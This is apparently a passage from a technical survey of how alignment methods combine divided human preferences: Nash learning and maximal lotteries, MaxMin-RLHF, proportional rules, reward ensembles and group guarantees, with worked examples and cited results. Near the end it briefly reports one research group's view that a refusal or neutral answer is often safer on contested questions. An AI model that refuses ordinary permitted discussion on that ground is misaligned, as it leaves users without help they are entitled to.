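The constant c depends only on the number of features. The result does not contradict the earlier impossibility result, because the developer here learns from many carefully varied pairs and assumes that one set of weights explains a rater's choices on all of them. A rater who slightly prefers A will switch to B after a smaller improvement in B than a rater who strongly prefers A, so choices on the other pairs reveal how strong the preference is. A developer probably could not vary the features of real text so freely.

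Shirali and colleagues use two comparisons per rater more modestly, to correct the standard method. For a given pair of answers, let m be the average difference in utility and V the variance of that difference across raters, with utilities scaled so that η = 1. The pooled share is then approximately

σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. Standard training leaves out the second term, and V is impossible to estimate from anonymous clicks. With linked clicks a developer can estimate it, and in a small simulation the correction brought the trained model closer to the one with the best average.

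They also tried a method that needs a judgment from every type of rater on every pair and learns only from pairs on which all the types agree. It works because raters sometimes pick the answer they like less. If one type prefers A by 1 and another prefers B by 3, both pick B about 26% of the time and both pick A about 3% of the time. The logarithm of that ratio is 2, exactly the difference between the strengths of their preferences. In a test with three simulated types who preferred texts of different lengths, this method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. But on a contested question, committed camps would almost never agree by accident, so the method would discard nearly all the data.

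Developers could instead let raters choose among three answers. Suppose half the raters value P at 1, S at 0.5 and Q at 0, and the other half have the reverse preferences. Every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if all raters were indifferent. But if raters pick one of the three answers at η = 4.6, about 45% choose P, 45% choose Q and 9% choose S, while indifferent raters would choose each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 econometrics result to show that one such choice per rater is enough to identify the distribution of preferences, provided that utilities are based on known features and the answers vary enough. Halpern and colleagues report a similar finding by Cherapanamjeri and others for best-of-three choices. Community Alignment already records one choice out of four, but a developer who splits these choices into anonymous pairs loses the extra information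 they provide.

The most direct approach is to ask raters how much better the preferred answer is. Ge and colleagues prove that asking each rater one question, whether their preference is stronger than a given threshold, can replace the two comparisons for almost any threshold. The proof requires that the developer can control both the size and the direction of the difference between the answers, and that all raters mean the same thing by "strongly prefer".

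Some training methods already use such ratings. According to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the work on HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset with graded comparisons, studied giving stronger preferences more weight in the loss. If the weights in the opening example were 0.1 and 0.9, B would win by about 90 to 10. But raters who know that strong preferences count for more have a reason to exaggerate.

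Raters could also be allowed to express no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines how much of an observed split reflects lasting differences between raters, and how much comes from forcing people without a preference to pick a side. Response times may also help, because people tend to decide faster when they feel strongly, and Halpern and colleagues cite recent work on using them. They are easy to collect, though a slow response may only mean that the answers were long.

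### Comparing one person's utility with another's

All these averages assume that a preference of 0.9 for one rater is nine times as strong as a preference of 0.1 for another. Arrow rejected that assumption, and it cannot be confirmed from clicks. If a rater's utilities were ten times larger and their η ten times smaller, every choice probability would stay the same. A careful rater with mild views can therefore be indistinguishable from a careless rater with strong ones. If a model uses the same η for everyone, more consistent raters are counted as caring more.

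One reply is that averaging only requires differences in utility to be comparable between people, because adding a constant to all of one person's utilities does not change which answer has the highest average. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, weighted averages are the only way of combining utilities that gives the same ranking for every set of utilities consistent with the choice probabilities. A rule that protects the worst-off person requires utility levels to be comparable too, since the developer has to know who is worst off.

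Another reply is to treat a common scale as a decision about fairness rather than a measurement. Ge and colleagues give every rater weights of the same overall length, which in effect gives everyone an equal say. That principle is defensible, but people who care little about any of the answers then count as much as people whose lives the question affects.

Rough comparisons may also be enough. In the 51–49 case, B has the higher average unless the developer has understated how strongly the majority cares, relative to the minority, by a factor of more than 8.6. Someone who doubts that utilities can be compared precisely might still accept that the error is smaller than that, but they could not rely on the comparison if a much smaller error would reverse the result.

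Even if a developer could measure the strength of preferences perfectly, it might not want to count every strong preference in full. Raters can feel strongly about what other people read, as in the example of the devout and secular communities, and weighting by strength would give those preferences more influence. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of how to combine utilities a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. They also doubt whether people have such utilities at all in some cases, and say the goal of training should then refer only to the probabilities of people's choices. Nash learning already works this way, so a developer who rejects comparisons of utility can still use it, but cannot rely on the distortion bounds to justify it.

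## Rules that follow pairwise majorities

Nash learning is based on a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed in 1984. For each pair of answers, the rule uses only the share of raters who prefer one to the other, and it never turns those shares into scores. If one answer beats every other by majority, the rule picks it. Otherwise it assigns probabilities to the answers, and the model draws its answer at random according to them.

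### From majority margins to a lottery

The majority margin of one answer over another is the share of raters who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second:

M(y, z) = Pr(y over z) − Pr(z over y)

In the main example, P has a margin of 0.20 over both S and Q, and S has a margin of 0.80 over Q.

A lottery gives each answer y a probability p(y), and the probabilities add up to 1. To compare two lotteries, draw an answer from each and take the average margin. A lottery p is maximal if no other lottery q beats it:

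sum over y and z of { p(y) · q(z) · M(y, z) } ≥ 0, for every lottery q

Testing p against single answers is enough, because its result against a mix is the average of its results against the answers in that mix.

In the main example, the maximal lottery always picks P. P ties with itself and beats S and Q, so any lottery that sometimes picks S or Q loses to P on average. Copeland's rule also picks P, while the Borda rule picks S.

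In the 35–33–32 example, the majorities form a cycle, so every answer loses to one of the others and no single answer can be maximal. When three answers form a cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

| Contest | Margin | Answer left out | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| S over Q | 0.36 | P | 0.36 |
| Q over P | 0.30 | S | 0.30 |
| P over S | 0.34 | Q | 0.34 |

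To check this against an opponent who always gives P, note that the lottery gives S 30% of the time, which loses to P by 0.34, and Q 34% of the time, which beats P by 0.30:

0.30 × (−0.34) + 0.34 × 0.30 = 0

The sums against S and Q are also zero, so the lottery ties with every answer and therefore with every other lottery.

### Why a maximal lottery always exists

Pairwise majorities define a game in which two players each secretly choose an answer. A rater drawn at random compares the two answers, and the player whose answer loses gives the other one point. A player's average winnings equal the majority margin of their answer over the opponent's. The game is zero-sum, because whatever one player wins the other loses. In the cycle, a player who always chose P would lose to an opponent who always chose Q, so players do better by being unpredictable.

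John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any such game, the highest average one player can guarantee equals the lowest average the other player can hold them to. Both players face the same rules here, so this amount must be zero. Some lottery therefore averages at least zero against every opponent, which is the definition of a maximal lottery. A linear programme can find one. Brandl and Brandt (2026) note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that an odd number of voters guarantees that there is only one.

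### Nash learning from human feedback

A chatbot has far too many possible answers for a linear programme to handle. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) have language models play the game instead. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

The developer first trains a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first. The developer can start with a language model prompted to compare answers and train it further on raters' choices. A preference model can reproduce the 67%, 68% and 65% majorities in the cycle, which no reward model can. With unlimited data, its estimate for P against S would also not depend on how many paraphrases of S the raters had seen. When data is limited, its estimates will be less reliable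 for pairs that raters seldom compared.

Next, the model in training, π, and an opponent, π′, answer the same prompt. The preference model's estimate that π has the better answer serves as the reward. The goal is to do as well as possible against the toughest opponent:

maximise over π: the minimum over π′ of Pr(π over π′)

A probability of winning is just (1 + margin)/2, so the best strategy is the same as in the game with margins.

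The opponent is a version of the model itself, an approach called self-play. If the model only faced its latest version, it could repeat the cycle forever, moving from S to P to Q and back to S. The average of all its past versions would converge, but storing many copies of a large model takes a lot of memory. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead uses an opponent that blends the current model with the starting model.

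Finally, both players pay a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the notation used for RLHF, the first player's payoff becomes

Pr(π over π′) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base) + (1/β) · KL(π′ ‖ π_base)

This game has exactly one equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove that if training can adjust each answer's probability separately, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the model after T steps is at most 8β²/(T + 1). If β doubles, the same guarantee therefore requires about four times as many steps.

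With the penalty, the model only approximates the maximal lottery. If the starting model in the main example gives the three answers equally often, the equilibrium at β = 10 is 63% P, 30% S and 7% Q. At β = 50, P reaches about 99%. (These values of β are not comparable with those for RLHF, because here β multiplies probabilities and not reward scores.)

### Tests on colours, summaries and chatbots

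Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning without the penalty leads to the maximal lottery. Their proof allows for raters who have no preference between two answers, as long as they choose at random.

They also repeated their colour experiments, in which the model trained with RLHF had not chosen blue, the majority's favourite. They trained another copy of the same small model with a self-play method called SPO, which samples several answers and rewards each for its average share of wins against the others. This model said "blue" with a probability close to 1, whether or not green was an option. When the population's preferences formed a cycle, it gave each colour about 33% of the time, whereas the RLHF model had given only green.

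The self-play model had some advantages over RLHF. It received the share of simulated voters who preferred each colour directly from the data, while RLHF had to learn a reward model. The researchers also made a tenth of the self-play model's training answers random colours, so no colour could drop out of training. The experiment shows that self-play can find the lottery when the majorities are known, but it does not test whether a preference model could learn those majorities from scattered clicks on real text.

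Munos and colleagues used a learned preference model to train models to summarise online posts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, the best version of Nash-MD beat an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time. That version trained against an opponent close to the current model but shifted slightly towards the starting model. Against the same baseline, pure self-play roughly tied, and a model trained only to beat the fixed starting model won 14.8% of the time. But win rates across Nash-MD's six settings ranged from 28% to 60%, and Munos and colleagues say they did not set out to show that either approach is better.

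Later self-play methods have raised scores on general chatbot benchmarks. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) independently rebuilt one of them, Direct Nash Optimization, in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. In each of three rounds, the model wrote five answers per prompt, and GPT-4o scored these and one answer of its own from 0 to 6. The researchers then applied direct preference optimisation to pairs of answers whose scores were far enough apart. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4o, in percent.

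| Model | Before training | Ordinary direct preference optimisation | Direct Nash Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7 | 37.0 | 45.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 | 7.1 | 18.4 |

Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and GPT-4o was teacher, opponent and final judge, which may have inflated the gains. Mistral's answers also became more than five times as long.

These gains are little evidence about contested questions. The practical version of the method gives each answer a single number, so its judgments cannot form a cycle. Those numbers come from one AI judge, whereas the theory concerns a divided population. Tsai and colleagues state that the practical version does not inherit the theoretical guarantees. They also cite SimPO, which keeps a single score per answer and reached 44.7% on the public version of the benchmark. INPO, a self-play method with a true pairwise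 preference model, reached 42.6% from a different starting point. A method evidently does not need to follow majorities to score high on this benchmark.

### Copies, near-copies and third answers

The stronger case for maximal lotteries is that, as a voting rule, they always pick the Condorcet winner if there is one. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that this requires a preference model only to identify the winner of each pairwise contest correctly. The Condorcet winner is still chosen if the model mistakes a 60–40 split for 75–25, but mistaking 51–49 for 49–51 can change the result completely.

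Under maximal lotteries, adding an exact copy of one answer doesn't change the probabilities of the others. Adding two paraphrases of S to the main example changed the Borda winner from S to P, but the maximal lottery gives P all the probability in both cases. Adding an exact copy of Q to the cycle splits Q's 34% between the two copies, while P stays at 36% and S at 30%.

Brandl and Brandt combine a stronger form of this condition with population-consistency, which requires that if two groups of raters would each accept the same lottery, the combined group should accept it too. Under mild background conditions, they prove that maximal lotteries is the only rule that satisfies both. A developer who wants population-consistency and even just the weaker condition on copies has to accept some randomness, because no rule without randomness satisfies both.

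Halpern and colleagues point out that adding a near-copy of an answer can still change the lottery, however close the copy is to the original. Suppose P beats S by 50.1% to 49.9%, and someone adds a version of S with slightly better wording that beats P by the same amount. All the probability then moves from P to the new version. This is most likely on evenly divided questions and much less likely in the main example, where P leads by 20 points.

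Third answers can still affect the result, though less than under the Borda rule. Removing an answer with zero probability doesn't change the lottery, because the opponent in the game only loses an option. But taking Q out of the cycle leaves P with a 67–33 win over S and raises P's probability from 36% to 100%.

The claim that the rule escapes Arrow's theorem needs qualification. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which considers the rule for comparing AI agents, says it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues make a similar claim. Both rely on a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt, which departs from Arrow's original conditions because it is about ranking lotteries instead of answers and restricts how people may compare one lottery with another.

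### When a majority takes everything

In the main example, the lottery gives P every time, although 40 of the 100 raters rank it last. It would do the same if the split were 51–49. Liu and colleagues warn that a model that gives only one answer can suppress minority views, especially when people ask for opinions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues would accept this result on democratic grounds.

Liu and colleagues offer a different defence. They prove that, without ties, Nash learning mixes answers exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and that the mix then contains at least three answers. Under their assumptions, a Condorcet winner is rare when there are many answers, so a chatbot should usually give a mix. But those assumptions do not describe raters who belong to camps.

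A lottery can also leave a minority out. Suppose P, the argument for the policy, comes in three wordings that form a cycle, and each beats S and Q 60–40. The lottery then picks only among the three wordings of P, so it never gives S or Q. If the only candidates are one answer for the policy and one against it, the lottery always gives the larger side's answer unless the two are exactly tied.

Even when distinct positions share the probability, their shares need not reflect their support. Suppose 49 raters rank the answers P, S, Q; 26 rank them S, Q, P; and 25 rank them Q, P, S. The lottery is 50% P, 2% S and 48% Q, although S and Q have almost equal first-choice support. If two of the 25 switch to the first ranking, P beats Q 51–49 and gets all the probability, so Q's share falls from 48% to zero. Proportional lotteries instead tie an answer's probability to its support.

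Shi and colleagues prove that replacing the game's payoffs with any smooth transformation of the pairwise shares cannot guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a chosen spread of answers, even if the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters perfectly. Their theorem covers games without a drift penalty. The penalty keeps some of S and Q in the main example, but how much of each depends on the starting model.

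### When users get different answers

In the cycle, two people who ask the same question get different answers about two thirds of the time. Nearly a quarter of the time, one gets the case for the policy and the other the case against it.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, defend lotteries partly by arguing that randomness is rare. Maximal lotteries randomize only when there is no Condorcet winner, and most studies of real elections find that one exists. In simulations with 15 voters whose preferences followed a common political model, a winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives and 59% of the time with 50. When the rule did randomize, it was usually among few alternatives. Under several models of voters' preferences, with up to 30 alternatives, the average lottery contained fewer than four.

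This defence conflicts with the one from Liu and colleagues. If Condorcet winners are common, users will seldom get different answers, but majorities will often decide the answer alone. If winners are rare, the reverse holds. A developer cannot use both defences for the same set of questions.

Brandl and colleagues also argue that lotteries suit decisions that people make often, such as where a group of coworkers should have lunch. Over many days, the results even out. They accept that a lottery for the US presidency would be highly controversial. A chatbot falls between these cases. Its answers to a common question will even out across users, but a person who asks once hears only one side. When majorities form a cycle, the alternative to a lottery is to give everyone the same answer, which loses to another by about two to one.

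Brandl and colleagues suggest that the probabilities can also stand for shares of something divisible, such as time or money. A chatbot could divide a single reply this way, basing 36% of the text on P, 30% on S and 34% on Q, so that every user sees the same material. But the raters compared three complete answers, and someone who likes P may dislike a reply that spends a third of its length arguing the opposite. The developer would have to show raters the combined reply as a fourth candidate, and it might lose to one of the other three.

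## Rules that protect minorities or share influence in proportion

A maximal lottery can leave a minority with nothing, as happens to the 40 opponents of P in the main example. A developer who finds this unfair could choose the answer that treats the worst-off group best, or give each position a share of the answers that matches its support. Either way, the developer needs to know which raters belong together, and comparisons alone are often not enough to determine this.

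### Raising the lowest group's satisfaction

Suppose each rater values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their last at 0.

| Group | P | S | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 raters | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 30 raters | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 raters | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lowest group | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A rule that protects the worst-off group picks S, because S leaves no group below 0.5. Varying the answer cannot raise this minimum. The satisfaction of the 60 and of the 10 adds up to 1 for every answer, so no mix gives both groups more than 0.5.

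Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought this principle into RLHF. Their method gives each group g its own reward function r_g and trains one language model for everybody:

maximise over π: the lowest, over groups g, of { average of r_g(x, y) over answers y from π } − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The groups are usually unknown, so the developer chooses how many to look for and starts with one reward model for each. An algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that makes that rater's recorded choices most probable, retrains each model on its assigned raters' choices, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. This requires a record of who made each comparison. The developer then trains the language model in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest average reward and moving the model towards that group's preferences.

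The original experiments used simulated raters. In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. Standard RLHF produced positive but long-winded reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. These two preferences are compatible, so the majority gave up little to satisfy the minority. On a disputed policy, however, an answer that pleases one camp often displeases another.

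A larger test used Tulu 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different tastes. A single reward model correctly predicted 70% of one group's choices when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% when the other group was ten times larger. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

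| Training | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 58 | 60 |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56 | 52 |
| One reward model, ten to one | 55 | 45 |

The MaxMin-RLHF model was trained on evenly split groups of users, so the row for equal groups is the fairer comparison. The test used only 50 prompts, and in the other two datasets the model's advantage over that row was three points or less.

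Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a single reward function must fit a group poorly if the group has distinctive preferences and makes up a small share of the data. They call this an impossibility result for RLHF with one reward. MaxMin-RLHF changes which group's losses count most, but it still produces one language model for everybody, so it cannot give every group its ideal answers either.

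### How much power the worst-off group gets

Group size does not affect the result under this rule. If the three groups had 98, 1 and 1 members, S would still win. Many people would accept that because S is a reasonable compromise, but a small group with extreme views can gain much more from the rule.

Suppose the ten raters who put Q first consider S almost as bad as P and value it at 0.1 instead of 0.5. The mix that best protects the worst-off group is now 33% P, 24% S and 43% Q, which gives all three groups about 0.45. Q becomes the most common answer, although 60 raters rank it last. A single rater who counted as a group would have the same effect. Raters can also gain by exaggerating. If the ten really value S at 0.5, claiming to value it at 0.1 raises their true satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.55.

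Comparisons cannot establish which group is worst off. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores leaves every predicted choice unchanged, but could stop that group from ever having the lowest average. A developer must therefore set a zero point for each group, for instance the average score of the starting model's answers. The rule then protects the group that has gained least from training, which may not be the least satisfied group.

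Later methods have kept the aim but changed how they pursue it. *MPO* (2025) cites practical limitations of MaxMin-RLHF and proposes combining different preferences in a post-processing step. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, describe a 2024 method by Ramesh and others called group robust preference optimization. It needs no separate reward models. It tells the language model which group a user belongs to and minimises the largest training loss of any group:

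minimise over π: the largest, over groups g, of loss_g(π)

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a group's choices. Brodkey and colleagues point out that a group whose loss is below the largest can still be far from the best result possible for it. Conversely, if one group clicks carelessly, no model can predict its choices well, but training will keep concentrating on it.

A minimum standard limits the power of a small group more directly. Brodkey and colleagues cite Latham and Moharrami (2026), who maximise the whole population's satisfaction while keeping protected groups above a fixed level. If the ten raters value S at 0.1 and every group must get at least 0.2, the highest average comes from a mix of 89% S and 11% Q. The ten raters get some protection, but Q no longer dominates.

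### Giving each position its share

A developer who wants answers to appear in proportion to their support could pick a rater at random and give that rater's favourite answer. In the main example, users would then see P 60% of the time, S 30% and Q 10%. Social choice theorists call this rule random dictatorship. Every rater has the same chance of deciding, and nobody gains by naming a false favourite.

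The method needs each rater's first choice, which pooled comparisons do not contain. The alternative hundred raters described alongside the main example produce the same pairwise results, although none of them puts Q first. In this twin population, the proportional shares are 60% P, 40% S and no Q. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, use such a pair of populations to prove that no method based only on pairwise shares can carry out random dictatorship. They look for the nearest thing that is possible, and ask four things of a rule:

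- Monotonicity: moving an answer up in some raters' rankings never lowers its probability.
- Pareto efficiency: if every rater prefers one answer to another, it gets at least as much probability.
- Population-proportional alignment: each answer's probability is at least α times the share of raters who put it first, where α is above zero and may depend on the population. At α = 1, the shares match exactly.
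- Population-bounded manipulability: raters who share a favourite cannot push its probability above a limit that rises with their number, and cannot make it certain unless they are the whole population.

The Borda rule and maximal lotteries fail the last two conditions because they can give one answer all the probability, no matter how narrow its lead is.

The proposed rule rests on a simple bound. Everyone who puts P first also prefers P to S and P to Q, so P's first-choice share cannot exceed its worst pairwise result. Write u(y) for the lowest share of raters who prefer y to any one rival. The rule gives each answer a probability in proportion to this number:

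probability of y = u(y) ÷ sum over z of u(z)

| Answer | Worst pairwise result | Probability | First-choice share | Share in the twin population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| S | 0.40 | 36% | 30% | 40% |
| Q | 0.10 | 9% | 10% | 0% |

The bounds add up to 1.1, so every position is guaranteed at least 1/1.1, or 91%, of its proportional share in either population. A developer can compute this guarantee from the comparisons themselves. In the earlier cycle of 35, 33 and 32 raters, the bounds add up to exactly 1, so the rule recovers the true shares. Supporters of a position can gain only a little by misreporting here. Kim and colleagues' bound implies that P's supporters cannot push P above 60%, and Q's cannot push Q above 10%.

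The guarantee can also be very weak. Suppose every comparison among 20 answers comes out 50–50. The rule gives each answer 5%, and no other rule could guarantee more with so little information. But half the raters might put the same answer first while the other half put it last, in which case that answer would get 5% rather than 50%, a tenth of its proportional share. Kim and colleagues prove that with M answers, no method based on pairwise shares can guarantee every position more than 2/M of its proportional share in all populations.

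Near-duplicates also distort the probabilities in less extreme cases. If two paraphrases of S are added to the main example and raters split evenly between the three versions, each version still gets 40% against P and at least 50% against everything else, so each has a bound of 0.4. Together they receive 63% of the probability, up from 36%, although only 30 raters put any version of S first. P falls to 32%. To prevent this, a developer would have to group the paraphrases before applying the rule.

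Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that their notion of proportion depends only on first choices. If half the raters rank the answers P, S, Q and the other half Q, S, P, an exactly proportional model never gives S, even though S is the only answer that nobody ranks last. The rule also doesn't distinguish disagreement from error. If a tenth of raters wrongly choose 1991 as the year the Berlin Wall fell, a proportional model gives that date a tenth of the time. The rule therefore makes sense only for questions that someone has already classified as contested.

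Proportionality conflicts with majority rule even when there are only two answers. If preferences split 60–40, majority rule requires the first answer every time, while any proportional rule requires the second answer some of the time. Kim and colleagues let developers choose a point in between by multiplying each u(y) by exp(c · u(y)), where c is zero or more. At c = 10, P's probability in the main example rises from 55% to 92%.

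In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, raters preferred the proportional rule's recommendations to randomly chosen films 60% of the time, against 78% for RLHF. But the proportional rule gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share, while RLHF gave some nothing. The evidence from language models is weaker. Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on simulated users, 80% of whom wanted one kind of answer and 20% another. In theory, with two kinds of answer, the less well-served group could get 100% of its share. When the groups differed over how expert the answer should be, it got only 14%, against 13% with direct preference optimisation. When they differed over friendliness, it got 50%, against 38%.

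### Reproducing the split with several reward models

Another approach keeps the disagreement by training a set of reward models, called an ensemble, in which each model ranks the answers in its own consistent way. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a test for such an ensemble. Each reward model has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that prefer the first equals the share of raters who do. Since an exact match is rarely achievable, they call an ensemble ε-pairwise calibrated if

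average over prompts and pairs of { (weight preferring y to z − share of raters preferring y to z)² } ≤ ε

In the main example, three reward models with the camps' rankings and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are perfectly calibrated. So are three with the twin population's rankings. Halpern and colleagues accept this ambiguity because they want any ensemble that reproduces the comparisons, whether or not it matches the real camps. The choice still affects what users see. If a developer trains one language model on each reward model and picks among them at random by weight, Q can appear a tenth of the time with the first set and hardly ever with the second.

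Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed is at most a constant times 1/ε, where ε is the allowed squared error, however many raters or answers there are. As in an opinion poll, if k raters are drawn at random and each contributes a reward model, the split among them matches the population's with an average squared error of at most 1/(4k). For a typical error of ten percentage points (ε = 0.01), 25 models are enough. However, finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known shares.

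They therefore build ensembles one reward model at a time. The first model learns to predict the observed shares, each new one learns to correct the remaining error, and the developer readjusts the weights each time. They tested this on four datasets with several judgments per pair, three from human raters and one from automated scores. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four reward models matched the splits better than any single model that always sides with the majority could, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

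That standard is easier to beat than it sounds. A model that always predicts the majority's choice treats a 60–40 split as 100–0. The standard does not cover ordinary Bradley-Terry models, which can predict 60–40. The data are also noisy. One of the datasets has four raters per pair, so if opinion is evenly divided, chance adds 0.0625 to the measured squared error, even for a perfect ensemble.

An ensemble could include a reward model for views that most people find repugnant. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove models that disagree with raters far more often than the best single model does, without losing too much calibration. But this can also remove a model that represents an ordinary minority. In the main example, a reward model with the ranking P, S, Q disagrees with a random rater on 30% of pairs, and one with the ranking Q, S, P disagrees on 70%. If the limit is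 twice the lowest possible rate, the ten raters who put Q first lose the only model that represents them.

Halpern and colleagues also doubt that calibration suits highly contested or sensitive issues, where they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. They see more use for it in creative work and recommendations. An ensemble can supply a slate of answers or let users pick a perspective, so a developer doesn't have to answer at random.

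### Guarantees for groups named in advance

Most of these rules give every user the same answer or the same lottery, though group robust preference optimization can give each group a different answer. Many chatbots have some information about the person asking, from account settings or earlier conversations, and could use it to vary the lottery. In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues used this approach to extend the distortion guarantee of Nash learning from the population as a whole to many groups at once.

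The developer lists the groups before training. The problem is hard because the groups may overlap. A young parent, for example, belongs to both the young people's group and the parents' group but can receive only one lottery. Training a separate model for every combination of ten groups could require 1,024 models, most of them with little data.

The method, called Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback, keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. A user receives a weighted mix of their groups' lotteries, and each comparison they make updates all of those groups. The finished model averages the mixes from every round of training. With enough data, no group on average noticeably prefers any single lottery to the model's answers. Each group's distortion is then at most the best possible bound for a whole population, which is 2.34 at η = 4.6. This distortion is measured against the best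 fixed lottery for that group, so the guarantee does not trade one group's satisfaction against another's. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite and the drift limit allows the model to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

For a given accuracy, the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of users. If that share is 1%, the method needs about ten times as many comparisons overall as if it is 10%.

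One test used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with groups that included people in a particular age group, people with children and people who worked from home. Averaged over many runs, the worst-served group's distortion was 1.08 with the method that treats groups differently and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving the four coffees equally often, which requires no learning, gave 1.12, so Nash learning was worse for the worst-served group than no learning. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing people of different ages and backgrounds, and the corresponding figures were 1.07 and 1.36. Brodkey and colleagues chose some of the groups because their preferences differed from the average, which favours the method that treats groups differently.

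Neither test involved a contested question, where the method could keep users from seeing opposing arguments. If each user's camp in the main example were known, a chatbot could give everyone their favourite answer and reach a distortion of 1, but supporters of the policy would then read only arguments for it. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small partly because they fear that extreme personalisation creates echo chambers.

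### Whom to ask next

A developer who wants to protect poorly served people can also collect more data from them. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study this choice when an AI model predicts most people's preferences and the developer can afford to check only some of the predictions. The predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. Ding and colleagues define a person's utility U as 1 minus the average squared error in the labels that represent them, and choose questions to maximise a measure of social welfare. The value of asking one more question is approximately proportional to

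expected error removed × the person's weight × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

At ρ = 1, only the weighted total error matters. A lower ρ favours people whom the labels represent badly. At ρ = −5, removing the same amount of error counts about 1.6 times as much for someone at U = 0.77 as for someone at 0.87. The developer can also use the weights to give a group priority for other reasons. After each question, the method recalculates the person's utility and moves on to the question with the highest value.

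Ding and colleagues tested the method on synthetic users from four regions, with a budget for checking 20% of the labels. The method raised average utility for the worst-represented tenth of users from about 77% to 87%, while random checks raised it to 82%. At ρ = 1, doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of users gave them more than a third of the budget and raised their utility by nine to ten points, but lowered it for the worst-represented users. Reducing ρ to −5 recovered part of that loss.

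These choices mattered much less after training. Ding and colleagues compared four settings of the priorities in two regions. For users seen in training, the trained models' utility varied by at most 0.13 points on any measure across those settings, while using their method instead of random checks raised it by at least 0.37 points. At this scale, better information about which predictions were wrong helped more than the choice of whom to favour.

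### Who draws the groups

Redrawing the groups can change the answer even if nobody's preferences change. When the ten raters who put Q first value S at 0.1, the rule that protects the worst-off group gives Q 43% of the time. If the developer instead treats the 40 opponents of P as a single group, their average satisfaction is 0 with P, 0.775 with S and 0.625 with Q. The rule then gives S 78% of the time, P 22%, and Q never.

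In MaxMin-RLHF, this could depend on how many groups the algorithm is told to find. With two groups, it would probably put the 40 opponents together, since they agree on two of the three comparisons, but with three it could separate them. Small factions therefore have a strong interest in being recognised as groups. They have less reason to seek recognition under exact proportionality, because a camp that splits in two keeps the same total share.

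Demographic categories are easier to explain to the public than clusters in the data, but Halpern and colleagues object that these categories account for only part of the variation in preferences. People who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and very narrow groups may have too little data. Brodkey and colleagues cite research on fairness in machine learning which found that guarantees for broad demographic groups can hide large errors for smaller groups within them. For example, a model could serve both women and rural users well on average but serve rural women badly.

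Allowing groups to overlap helps, because a developer can add rural women to the list without removing women or rural people. But the developer must still write the list before training, and the chatbot needs data on which groups each user belongs to when it answers. For religion or political views, that means collecting or guessing information that many users would rather keep private. Ensembles and proportional rules avoid these requirements, but they guarantee nothing to any particular group.

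When a developer names groups, minimum standards may be easier to debate than weights. Ding and colleagues prove that if the groups do not overlap and the budget can meet all the minimums at once, some set of weights will select questions that meet them. A developer can therefore start with a public commitment, such as a minimum accuracy for each group, and then work out the weights. The theorem applies to the accuracy of labels, not to satisfaction with answers.

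## Rules that define a set of acceptable answers

A minimum standard can apply to answers as well as to groups. A developer can ask which answers have enough support for the model to give them, rather than which answer or mix is best. This may be an easier question on a disputed policy, because people often accept answers they would not have chosen.

Suppose each of the hundred raters accepts their top two answers and rejects the third. All 100 then accept S, the 60 supporters of P accept P, and the other 40 accept Q. An approval threshold permits every answer that at least a fixed share of raters accept.

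| Threshold | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| 90% | S |
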